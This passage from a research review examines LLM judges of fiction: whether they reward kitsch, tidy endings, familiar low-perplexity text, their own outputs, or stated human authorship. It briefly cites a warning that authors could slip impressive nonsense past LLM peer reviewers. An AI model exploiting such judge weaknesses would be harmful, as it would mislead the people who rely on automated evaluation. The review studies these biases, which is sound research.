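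Some of the evidence on stories supports him. For example, general readers in a study by Ismayilzada and colleagues rated machine stories highly for creativity, even though they complained that machine writing was wordy. Similarly, Surge AI argues that voters on LMArena, a public website where users compare pairs of answers, often spend only a few seconds on each comparison and reward confident, polished prose, although it gives no data on voting times.

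The professional writers noticed that Kimi's metaphors made no sense, so not everyone shares the weakness. But they were experienced readers with time to think, and Kimi's story is far easier to understand than a bleeding opera, so the comparison with Heilig's models is loose. A proper test of Shevlin's point would ask people to rate the same texts out of 10 with the same instructions. The Star mentions no human raters in Heilig's experiment.

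Even if people are just as easy to impress, a model's mistakes could do more damage. A panel of human readers will usually include someone who asks what a sentence means, while a developer who uses one model as a judge applies the same taste to every text. Adding judges from other companies may not help much, because the three in the five-sentence experiment agreed closely. Shevlin warned that processes with little human oversight could be "ripe for exploitation." He gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions, where an author who knew of the weakness could add impressive nonsense to a paper.

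## Sentimental tone, tidy structure and uplifting endings

Surge AI's writers rejected Kimi K2's metaphors but accepted Gemini's story, which ends with a stated lesson about growing up. Sentimental scenes, plots without loose ends and comforting conclusions are also habits of machine-like prose, and a story can have all of them without any strained metaphors. Researchers have measured these habits in models' stories several times but have hardly tested whether LLM judges reward them.

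### Ten prize-winning stories and ten by GPT-4o

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, argue that models write sentimental, conventional stories because of how companies train them. Kitsch is work that looks like art but aims at mass appeal. They use three criteria from the philosopher Tomas Kulka: kitsch shows a subject that reliably moves people, such as love, family or loss; it shows the subject competently and conventionally, so that everyone recognizes it at once; and it adds nothing to what people already associate with the subject. For example, an Eiffel Tower fridge magnet reminds its owner of a happy week in Paris but means nothing to someone who has never been there.

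According to Klinge and colleagues, training pushes models toward all of this because learning to predict the next word favors common phrases and emotions, and later training on human ratings favors whatever most people like. They also argue that a model has no artistic intention, which would make every machine story kitsch whatever its content. A survey can test whether readers find the stories kitschy, but it can't test that claim.

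The survey used ten stories of about 500 words, all winners of a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o summarized each one in under 20 words and then wrote a new story from the summary alone. One of the winners is about Tom, who drinks on a park bench and remembers drunkenly shouting for Bella in a children's playground. GPT-4o reduced this to "a parent's heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss" caused by neglect and addiction. Its own story has a father called Sam, a bottle of whiskey and a stuffed lion that belonged to his dead five-year-old. It ends with the thought that "maybe, just maybe, he could honor her memory by trying to change himself."

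The summary may have encouraged the sentimentality, because it mentions the emotions but leaves out the bench and the playground. A human writer who started from "heartbreaking guilt and despair" might also have added a stuffed lion.

In a pilot study, 60 people recruited online read pairs of stories without being told who wrote them and picked the kitschier one. They chose GPT-4o's story 50.7% of the time, about as often as chance. Participants also wrote down their definitions of "kitsch", and these conflicted, so in the main study 101 new readers first chose one of four definitions. Each then read five pairs and picked the kitschier story and the one they enjoyed more.

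| Chosen definition of kitsch | Readers | Called GPT-4o's story kitschier | Enjoyed GPT-4o's story more, if they called the human story kitschier | Enjoyed GPT-4o's story more, if they called it kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to stock emotions | 35 | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Instantly accessible | 17 | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

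The first two definitions match Kulka's criteria, and readers who used them usually found GPT-4o's story kitschier. Across all four groups, readers enjoyed GPT-4o's story more in 67% of cases, even though the human stories had won prizes.

### Why readers can enjoy kitsch

For 22 of the readers, "kitschy" meant "bad," but the others used it to describe a kind of story, so they could find a story kitschy and like it better without contradicting themselves. A story about a grieving father lets readers draw on their own memories of love and loss, and a familiar plot takes little effort to follow. Klinge and colleagues cite a psychological theory called hedonic fluency, which holds that people like things more when they are easier to take in. On this view, the qualities that make a story kitschy also make it pleasant.

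The figures in the last two columns seem to support this, but the wording of the definitions produced some of the pattern. The "instantly accessible" definition described a kitschy story as "skillfully written and pleasant to read." The "bad art" definition called it low in quality and possibly "not fun to read." Readers who applied these definitions would tend to enjoy the kitschier story in the first group and dislike it in the second, whatever the stories were like. The survey shows that many readers enjoy stories they consider kitschy, but not that they enjoy them because they are kitschy.

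The study by Klinge and colleagues also gives little information about endings. The instructions allowed readers to vote before finishing a story, so some may never have reached Sam's resolve to change. The study used only one model, from 2024, and no LLM judges. A judge that preferred GPT-4o's stories would have agreed with most of these readers.

### Experts on machine-written endings in 2023

Experts judged endings directly in *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023). Eight writers and writing teachers helped develop 14 yes-or-no questions about short stories. Ten other experts, including lecturers, literary agents and writers with MFAs, then answered them for 12 *New Yorker* stories and 36 stories that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had written from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Three experts read each story without knowing its author.

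Five of the questions concern endings, structure or stated meaning. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers from the experts. The same three models also answered the questions as judges, and the last column gives their agreement with the majority of the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* | Judges' agreement with experts |
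|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ending feel natural and earned? | 8.3 | 19.4 | 33.3 | 91.7 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| Are the turns both surprising and appropriate? | 11.1 | 19.4 | 30.6 | 88.9 | −0.07 to 0.00 |
| Do the parts form a satisfying whole? | 22.2 | 33.3 | 55.6 | 91.7 | −0.17 to −0.01 |
| Is the pacing balanced? | 8.3 | 52.8 | 61.1 | 94.4 | −0.22 to 0.05 |
| Is there subtext as well as surface meaning? | 2.8 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

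The experts objected to endings that moralized, forced a statement of theme or were unrealistically happy, but also to endings that stopped abruptly or abandoned threads. One wrote that the AI "rarely knew how to end a story" and kept widening its scope until the narration left the characters for their legacy and the wider world. Another described action that falls and then "just plateaus until the thing finally ends." The question they were answering favored closure, so they weren't objecting to resolved plots as such. They praised *New Yorker* endings that were surprising but seemed inevitable afterwards, and that left something to interpret.

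The way the researchers lengthened the stories may have caused some of the aimless endings. The models usually wrote less than the researchers wanted, so they were asked to expand each story repeatedly, as many as 20 times, until its length was within 200 words of the human story's. Repeated expansion could easily make an ending go on too long.

The judges' scores are also hard to interpret, because a judge that approved of every ending and one that answered at random would both have a kappa near zero. The scores therefore show that these models couldn't apply the experts' standard, but not that they liked moralizing or happy endings. The models are now long out of date. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 usually agreed with the experts when choosing between two whole stories from this set, but it may have recognized the better ones by something other than their endings.

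### How often model stories end well

The most direct count of happy endings also comes from an older model. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, took plot summaries of recent films from Wikipedia, leaving out the best-known films. They gave GPT-4 each film's genres and a disguised version of its title and opening situation, and had it write a summary of its own. Readers with a background in English or story analysis then classified 440 of the summaries by how the main character's fortunes change:

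| Shape of the story | Human | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, then final fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

In more than half of GPT-4's plots, a character got into trouble and then out of it, which was also the most common shape among the human-written film plots. GPT-4 also placed the major setback and the climax earlier than the human writers did, leaving less room for suspense. Popular films are not known for bleak endings, so the gap between GPT-4 and human writers might be wider with literary fiction.

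*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) found a similar pattern in 11,800 stories by GPT-4o-mini, 50 for each of 236 countries. In the typical plot, someone returns to a small town, organizes a festival or revives a tradition, and brings the community back together. Conflicts are minor and romance is rare. However, the study has no human stories for comparison, and it prompted the model for a "potential Norwegian story" or a "potential Angolan story." This wording invites stories about national heritage, which may explain some of the festivals.

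The best evidence on newer models concerns tidiness. Russell and colleagues studied five recent models and found fewer subplots and more stated themes than in human fiction. They also had a model rate how continuous each story's chain of cause and effect was, and the average was 4.20 out of 5 for the machine stories and 3.92 for the human ones. Human authors left the main character's choices morally ambiguous in 59% of stories, compared with 38% for the models. Among the models, Gemini wrote the tidiest endings, while GPT-5.4 more often left a reconciliation incomplete or ambiguous.

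Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, measured how early a story gives its ending away. They stopped after each sentence, from 10% of the way through to nearly the end, and had a Qwen model write 100 possible endings from the text so far. A smaller Qwen model then checked which of them matched what really happened. At each point, the measure is

no-rate = (number of endings that do not match) / 100

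A no-rate of 0.85 means that 85 of the 100 guesses were wrong. Over the last fifth of the story, the no-rate averaged 0.607 for *New Yorker* fiction and 0.215 for stories by ten leading models. Qwen therefore guessed the outcome correctly about two times out of five for *New Yorker* stories and almost four times out of five for machine stories.

Part of this gap may arise because Qwen resembles the models that wrote the stories and would have ended them the same way. Sui and colleagues compared the measure with five human readers' ratings of tension and found a correlation of 0.66. But the readers rated only six stories, so a correlation of that size could easily be chance. A predictable ending also isn't necessarily happy, since readers can see many tragedies coming.

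### Whether judges reward these endings

No published experiment seems to have changed only a story's ending, its stated moral or the order of its events and then measured the effect on a judge's score. For Sam's story, such a test would change only the last few sentences, comparing the hopeful ending with one of equal length in which he pours another drink. Models have been shown to write tidy, comforting stories, but the claim that judges prefer stories for these qualities is inferred from comparisons between whole stories, which differ in many other ways.

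Individual verdicts suggest that judges favor sentiment, tidy structure and uplifting endings, but the judges could have preferred the same texts for their length or vocabulary. One judge preferred a machine's paragraph to Annie Ernaux's and praised the "evolving realization" of the machine's narrator. GPT-3.5 gave full marks to stories in which organ music unites an empire.

The most relevant comparison comes from Sui and colleagues, who scored stories with EQ-Bench's rubric, using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The ten leading models averaged 81.9 out of 100 and the *New Yorker* stories 78.6, so the more predictable stories did slightly better. They point out that none of the rubric's 22 criteria directly covers tension. One criterion covers following instructions, which may have favored the models, because only they wrote for the benchmark's prompts.

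The judge didn't favor predictable stories in general. It gave two collections of amateur fiction only 60.9 and 45.8, although their endings were also much easier to guess than the *New Yorker*'s.

Sui and colleagues then tried to make the models' stories less predictable. Before writing, the model studied the structure of an admired short story and drew up a detailed plan of what to reveal and what to withhold. These are the results for the same 32 prompts with and without the plan:

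| Model | Late no-rate: without plan | Late no-rate: with plan | Judge's score: without plan | Judge's score: with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.137 | 0.340 | 82.0 | 85.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.296 | 82.9 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.443 | 83.8 | 81.2 |

With planning, the endings became significantly harder to predict for all three models, but none of the changes in score was significant. If the judge strongly favored early resolution, it should have given the planned stories lower scores, so tension seems to have little effect on its scoring. The test is loose, though, because planning probably improved the stories in other ways, which could have hidden a small penalty, and 32 stories per model are too few to rule out a difference of two or three points.

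*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* found that the judge's surprise scores for Reddit stories were unrelated to the readers' scores. This would also be consistent with indifference. A judge that doesn't detect surprise wouldn't reward it, so a tidy story wouldn't score lower for being predictable.

The closest controlled test of sentimentality uses factual answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested LLM judges and typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The judges compared pairs of answers to math and science questions, in which one answer had been made to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. These models therefore penalized emotion, which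 is reasonable for a math explanation, but the result might not carry over to a story about a dead child. Across all the bias tests, the LLM judges from 2026 were less biased than the decision models.

Experiments on order have scrambled words or sentences, not plots. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) swapped neighboring sentences or deleted one, but it tested the written advice that models gave, not their scores. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) asked small models to choose between a very short story and the same words in random order. All of them reliably chose the real story when asked which was "better." When asked which was "more creative," the base models still passed the test, but every model with post-training failed, and one preferred the scrambled words 87% of the time. These models have seven billion parameters and are far weaker than the judges in current benchmarks,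 but the missing experiment on endings could also give different results depending on which word the question uses for quality.

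## Do judges reward text they find familiar?

Besides properties of the text such as metaphors, length and tidy endings, a judge's score may depend on how close the text is to what the judge would have written. Researchers have studied this mostly through self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own output, since that output is the text most like its own writing. Nearly all of their experiments use chat answers, news summaries, code or medical advice, so we should be careful about applying the results to stories.

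These studies consider three main causes, which predict different things:

| Proposed cause | What experiments should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Recognition: the judge can tell that it wrote the text | The preference is strongest where the judge can identify its own text, and unrelated models' text gets no advantage |
| Familiarity: the judge favors text it finds predictable | Any text with low perplexity for the judge gets the same advantage, whoever wrote it |
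| Quality: the judge's text really is better | People and unrelated judges prefer the same text |

Win rates alone can't show whether a judge is biased toward its own writing. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a strong model that usually votes for itself may be biased or may write better answers. A judge that makes many mistakes can also look biased toward itself, and much of the recent work tries to remove that effect.

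The difference between recognition and familiarity matters most for fiction, because in most experiments on stories the judge had written few or none of the texts. Recognition of its own work can't explain why a judge prefers stories by another company's model, but familiarity could.

### Self-recognition: the 2024 experiments

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gives evidence that models favor their own text because they recognize it. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare news summaries for quality and, separately, identify which summaries were their own. Without special training, the models identified their own summaries better than chance, and GPT-4 did best. The researchers then trained models further to change how well they recognized their own summaries, and found that self-preference increased roughly linearly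 with recognition.

Better writing doesn't explain the result. Panickssery and colleagues checked whether the extra training had improved the models' summaries by having the trained models compare their new summaries with their old ones. The models slightly preferred the old ones.

However, all three models most easily distinguished their own summaries from those written by people. A model can do that by recognizing that a text is machine-written, without knowing which model wrote it. Some of the measured self-recognition may therefore have been recognition of machine text in general, which would be relevant to stories by any model.

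### GPT-4's votes for itself

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared models' verdicts with people's, which the 2024 study did not do. It used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, each with a visitor's vote between two models' answers. Eight of the models in the collection judged the same pairs. The researchers showed them every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

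They measured a judge's self-preference on the pairs that included one of its own answers:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred the other)

A score of 0 means that the judge agrees with people equally often whether they voted for its answer or against it. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight. Its votes were as follows:

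| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 1,960 |
| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 | 278 |

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where people preferred GPT-4's answer (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 cases where they preferred the other answer (42.5%). In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave a list, while GPT-4 first explained that, as a language model, it could not see physical objects. The human voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

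Despite the large gap of 0.520, GPT-4 chose its own answer only slightly more often than people did. It did so in 2,012 of 2,238 pairs (90%), while people chose GPT-4's answer in 1,960 (88%), a difference of 52 pairs.

An example shows how such a small difference can produce such a large gap. Suppose a second group of people votes on the same pairs, also chooses GPT-4's answer 1,960 times, and disagrees with the first group on 268 pairs, as often as GPT-4 did. Because the totals match, the disagreements must split evenly, with 134 in each direction. The second group then agrees with the first on 1,826 of the 1,960 pairs where the first group chose GPT-4's answer (0.932) and on 144 of the other 278 (0.518). The gap is 0.414, about four-fifths of GPT-4's, although none of these voters has an answer of their own to favor.

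The formula produces this gap because GPT-4 was usually much stronger than its opponents. When the stronger model loses a vote, the two answers were often close in quality or the voter was careless, so another reader may well vote the other way. The size of the gap depends on how often two groups of people would disagree, which the data do not show. If they disagreed half as often, the gap would be 0.207.

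The remaining difference is probably not due to chance. If GPT-4 favored its own answers no more than people did, its 268 disagreements would split as unevenly as 160 to 108 less than 1% of the time. But bias may not be the cause, since a judge that read more carefully than the typical visitor would also choose the stronger writer more often.

The same arithmetic can give a negative score to a model that people usually vote against. That may be why three older open models, including Dolly and StableLM, seemed to rate their own answers too low.

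### The perplexity test

Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judges favor their own answers because those answers are more predictable to them. They binned pairs of answers by the difference in the judge's perplexity between answer A and answer B. For each bin, they calculated how often the judge chose answer A and how often humans did.

People also tended to prefer the answer with lower perplexity, but four of the six models tested followed perplexity more closely than people did. The researchers separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. For the same four models, an answer with low perplexity had about the same advantage whether the judge or another model had written it.

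If this holds for stories, it would explain why judges favor fiction by models unrelated to them. One model's prose would be predictable to other models trained on similar data, so a judge would favor it for the same reason it favors its own.

Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so their test of what causes self-preference leaves out both models, even though GPT-4 had the strongest apparent self-preference. They added several Llama models, whose judgments also followed perplexity more closely than people's did. But the collection had no human votes on those models' own answers, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison of how a judge treats its own text and other text.

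Noise in the human votes could also explain why models seem to favor low-perplexity text more than people do. Suppose good answers tend to have low perplexity, and people and models both respond only to quality. If individual visitors vote more erratically than a model does, their preference for good answers will look weaker in every bin, and so will their apparent preference for low perplexity. The models' choices would then follow perplexity more closely than people's, even if the models gave no weight to perplexity itself.

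### Equally bad answers by other models

The best way to test whether a judge favors its own answers is to look at cases where its answer is worse than the alternative. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) measured how often judges preferred their own answer in such cases, using tasks with checkable answers. On one set of tasks, eleven models' average rates ranged from 39.6% to 67.6%. A judge choosing at random would prefer its own answer 50% of the time, so most of these rates could come from judges that couldn't tell which answer was right.

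Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison to tests of whether judges favor their own answers. When a judge's own answer had lost to a reference answer, they replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to that reference, and had the judge vote again. If the judge votes for the other model's losing answer as readily as for its own, authorship can't explain its vote for its own.

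These are some of the results. The last column shows how much more likely the judge was to vote for its own bad answer than for another model's:

| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over its vote for another model's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, summaries from CNN | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-4, summaries from XSum | 47.2% | −22.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
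| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

Roytburg and colleagues found that, across 37,448 pairs, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the judge was voting on another model's bad answer. About half of the earlier findings they retested were no longer statistically significant. Some larger models still showed a clear bias, so the effect exists but is much smaller than originally reported.

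The two GPT-4 rows reuse the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' study. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own losing summaries than for other models', the opposite of what we would expect if it favored text it recognized as its own. The samples are small (59 and 104 summaries), and GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, using instructions the researchers had tuned against a few human judgments.

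Roytburg and colleagues attribute the shared 89.6% to uncertainty, meaning that judges vote erratically on questions they got wrong themselves. In support, they found that a judge's votes were about as uncertain on its own bad answers as on other models'. But every answer in the comparison came from a model, so a judge that favors familiar, machine-like text would also vote for other models' bad answers. This method would count all of those votes as part of the baseline. The experiment is strong evidence against recognition as the main cause, but it can't distinguish erratic voting from a general preference for machine text.

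### Separating quality from style

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a panel of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) to estimate how good each answer was. A judge's score is the share of comparisons it awards to its own answers, minus the share the panel awards to those answers. As a check, people compared 100 pairs of answers and agreed with the panel on 74.

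When Qwen2.5 72B competed with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen awarded itself 52.3% of the comparisons and the panel awarded it 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated itself by the panel's standard. Without the correction, Qwen would have appeared to favor its own text, because Llama awarded it only 50.0%.

Larger models had lower self-preference scores. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. But a very small model could get a high score by guessing. If the panel gave such a model only 8% of its comparisons and the model voted at random, it would give itself 50% and score 42 points without favoring anyone. The pattern may mostly show that small models are poor judges.

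The researchers then tested whether style was responsible. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous," and the judges compared them again. With the attractive style, the score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2, and the 70-billion-parameter version's score fell from 3.3 to 1.4. With the humorous style, the score of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 8.4 to 5.9. An automatic comparison suggested that the rewriting had changed the meaning of the answers little.

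Style therefore seems to account for part of these models' self-preference. Both recognition and familiarity would predict this, because rewriting hides the author and also makes the wording less typical of the judge. A simpler possibility is that a capable model improves a weak answer when rewriting it. The two answers would then be closer in quality, and an erratic judge's score would fall even if its preferences had not changed.

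In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same collection of conversations, UltraChat. Compared with each other, the resulting models had self-preference scores of 2.1 and 1.1. Meta's and Alibaba's own post-trained versions scored 6.1 and 7.6.

This fits the familiarity explanation well. Two models trained on the same conversations write more alike, so each has less reason to favor its own answers over the other's. But self-preference would also fall if both models came to prefer the style of their shared training data to all human writing, because neither would be favoring itself over the other. The leading chat models may already share a preference like this. The three judges of the five-sentence stories came from different companies and agreed closely, so low self-preference wouldn't mean that any of them is neutral between human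 and machine prose.

### Code, health answers and low perplexity

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested familiarity and recognition together. Their judges answered yes or no to whether an output met a given requirement. The outputs were programs, answers to prompts with strict formatting instructions, and medical advice. Software could check whether the programs and formatted answers met the requirement, but for the medical advice the researchers relied on a majority vote of five models.

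Their measure compares a judge's mistakes on its own work with its mistakes on other work:

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge wrongly passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 20 on code. It wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed. GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to spot because it was the best at programming in the group. When the researchers used only tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, the ratio fell to 5.5, which is still a large bias.

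To test familiarity, they sorted the outputs by the judge's perplexity and recalculated the ratio within the most predictable quarter. If judges favored their own work only because they found it predictable, the ratio there should be close to 1. To test recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written each output, and calculated separate ratios for the outputs that it claimed and those that it did not. These are the combined results for nine open-weight judges:

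| Task | Ratio in the lowest-perplexity quarter | Ratio when the judge recognized its own output | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Medical advice | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Formatting instructions | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On code, the judges still favored their own work when its perplexity was low, but only when they recognized it. Pombal and colleagues conclude that self-preference is linked more to recognition and length than to perplexity. For medical advice and formatting instructions, however, the ratio in the lowest quarter is so close to 1 that familiarity could still explain nearly all of the self-preference.

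A quarter of the outputs is also a broad group, and a judge's own text probably has lower perplexity than the other text in it, so the comparison only partly removes the difference in familiarity. The recognition results could appear even if authorship has no effect on a judge's verdicts. If a judge tends to claim code as its own when the code looks correct to it, it will pass more of the failing code it claims than of the failing code it doesn't.

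A model that misreads a programming problem when writing a solution may misread it again when judging, and so accept its own wrong program. This could happen even if the judge neither recognizes the program as its own nor assigns it low perplexity. It would also explain why OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was more lenient toward GPT-5's failures than toward its own, with ratios of 9.0 and 6.0. Similarly, whatever leads a model to choose a metaphor when writing fiction may also lead it to rate that metaphor highly as a judge.

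Length had a large effect on the ratio for code, which rose for all twelve judges from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of their own programs to 5.32 for the longest. For medical advice, it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10. Longer outputs may just be harder to check, but the result is a reason to control for length in any test on stories.

### Answers in other languages

If judges mainly follow perplexity, perplexity should predict their choices well on any material. *Fairness or Fluency?* tested this with multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. In the main example, M-Prometheus-14B, an open model trained for evaluation, chose between two answers that were sometimes in different languages. The correlation between its preference and the difference in the answers' log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring those values shows that the difference in log perplexity can account for about 9%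 to 16% of the variation in the judge's preference.

An answer's language affected the judge's choice even after accounting for perplexity. For the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Taking language into account improved predictions of the judge's choices most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

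This is evidence against perplexity as a complete explanation, but the experiment deliberately excluded differences in phrasing, and phrasing is much of what a judge might find familiar in a story. The researchers wanted to measure how expected the content of each answer was, so they had GPT-4.1 put it into the judge's usual phrasing before they computed its perplexity, and they counted only the words that carried the answer. The answers were also short and either right or wrong, so a good judge had a strong reason to ignore perplexity.

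### Choosing the ingredients of a story

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest of these experiments to fiction. Ten recent models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. All ten models then scored all 300 selections for originality, coherence, how well the ingredients depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling. The judges were not told which model had made each selection.

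No stories were written, so the judges had no prose style to recognize. Each model still had characteristic preferences, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

On a scale from 1 to 7, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others, GPT-5.5 by 0.86 and Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.51. Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored theirs significantly lower. But nearly every other judge also liked Kimi's selections. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how well each model's selections scored overall, Chae and colleagues found almost no self-preference on average (0.003 points). This figure leaves out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost everything the same scores. Average self-preference was also not significant in an analysis that included them and let the effect vary by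 judge, though judges differed considerably.

The experiment shows that models don't generally overrate their own choice of plots and characters, but it provides little evidence about whether they overrate prose that sounds like theirs. Every selection used sentences from the same list, so a judge's own selections had no advantage in wording, and Chae and colleagues did not measure perplexity. They see the result as evidence against the familiarity explanation because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it, but that interpretation goes too far.

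The study also uses the judges' combined opinion to correct for quality. If all ten models share a taste for certain story elements, the correction treats selections with those elements as better, so the result doesn't show the shared taste. In a separate part of the study, labels naming the judge as the author did change the scores, but this is a different effect from a judge recognizing a text without a label.

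### What carries over to fiction

Self-preference, in the strict sense of a model favoring its own output, probably explains little of how judges rate stories. The effect shrinks in every study that controls for quality or noise, though it remains large for some models on some tasks. Recognition could still play a part if judges recognize machine writing in general, but something else would have to explain why they favor it.

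Quality is harder to rule out as an explanation in fiction than in code. Software can show that a program fails, but not that a story's ending is false. A panel of models can't settle the question either. If Chen and colleagues' method used the three judges of the five-sentence stories as its panel, the machine stories would count as better by definition, and the experts who preferred the human ones would appear biased. The standard for stories has to come from human readers, and researchers must first decide which ones.

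Familiarity is a plausible cause of the preference for machine text, but the evidence from stories is weak. The judge of the Reddit stories gave lower scores to stories with higher perplexity, even among those written by humans, though careless writing could explain that. Heilig's results with nonsense text suggest that a familiar style may matter more than predictable wording. Judges' preferences between chat answers also changed when the answers were rewritten in a different style, which is consistent with this.

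A better test could use the drafts and edits that professional writers ranked for the LAMP corpus. Researchers could measure an open-weight judge's perplexity on each version and compare pairs of similar length in which the writers preferred the edit. If familiarity drives the judge's choices, the judge should reject the edit most often where editing raised the paragraph's perplexity most.

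## What changes when the judge is told who wrote the text

Most of the judges described so far favored machine writing even though the texts carried no author's name. In experiments that name a machine as the author, the text's score usually falls. Researchers call the effect of a stated author on the score "attribution bias". The drop is evidence against one possible explanation for the judges' preference, that they recognize machine writing and favor it because a machine wrote it, since naming a machine should then raise the score.

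### One bus journey in thirty styles

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026), first released in October 2025 as *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, compared attribution bias in people and language models. Its texts come from *Exercises in Style* (1947), in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident 99 times. In each version, a man argues with another passenger on a bus and later gets advice about his clothes from a friend.

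The researchers chose 30 of these retellings in Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a dream and a version in Cockney dialect. For each one, GPT-4 followed a short instruction to rewrite Queneau's plain opening version, for example as science fiction. Then 556 people and 13 language models other than GPT-4 read pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the named style.

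Some judgments were blind, with the passages marked only A and B. Others came with correct labels ("Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4"), and the rest had the same labels swapped. In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote all 30 versions, and the same 14 judged them against Queneau's. The table shows how often each group chose the machine passage:

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Shift from correct to swapped |
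|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, passages by GPT-4 | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, passages by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The passages were identical in all three conditions, so the labels must have caused the shift. All 13 models in the first experiment shifted their preferences toward the passage with the human label, and each shifted further than people did on average. Because both labels changed at once, the experiment can't show whether the human label helped or the AI label hurt.

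One of the original labels named Queneau, a celebrated author who had invented the styles himself, so a judge could reasonably expect his version to match them best. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the models with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored," and again with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI." The shifts were similar, which rules out Queneau's fame as the main cause.

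### How the judges explained their choices

The models' reasons also often changed with the labels. Wright's Cockney version respells words to imitate the accent, while GPT-4's relies mostly on slang. The models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 judgments when the labels were correct and in 35 of 39 when they were swapped. Claude 3.5 Haiku had praised Wright's "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent," but when the same passage was labeled as AI, Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible."

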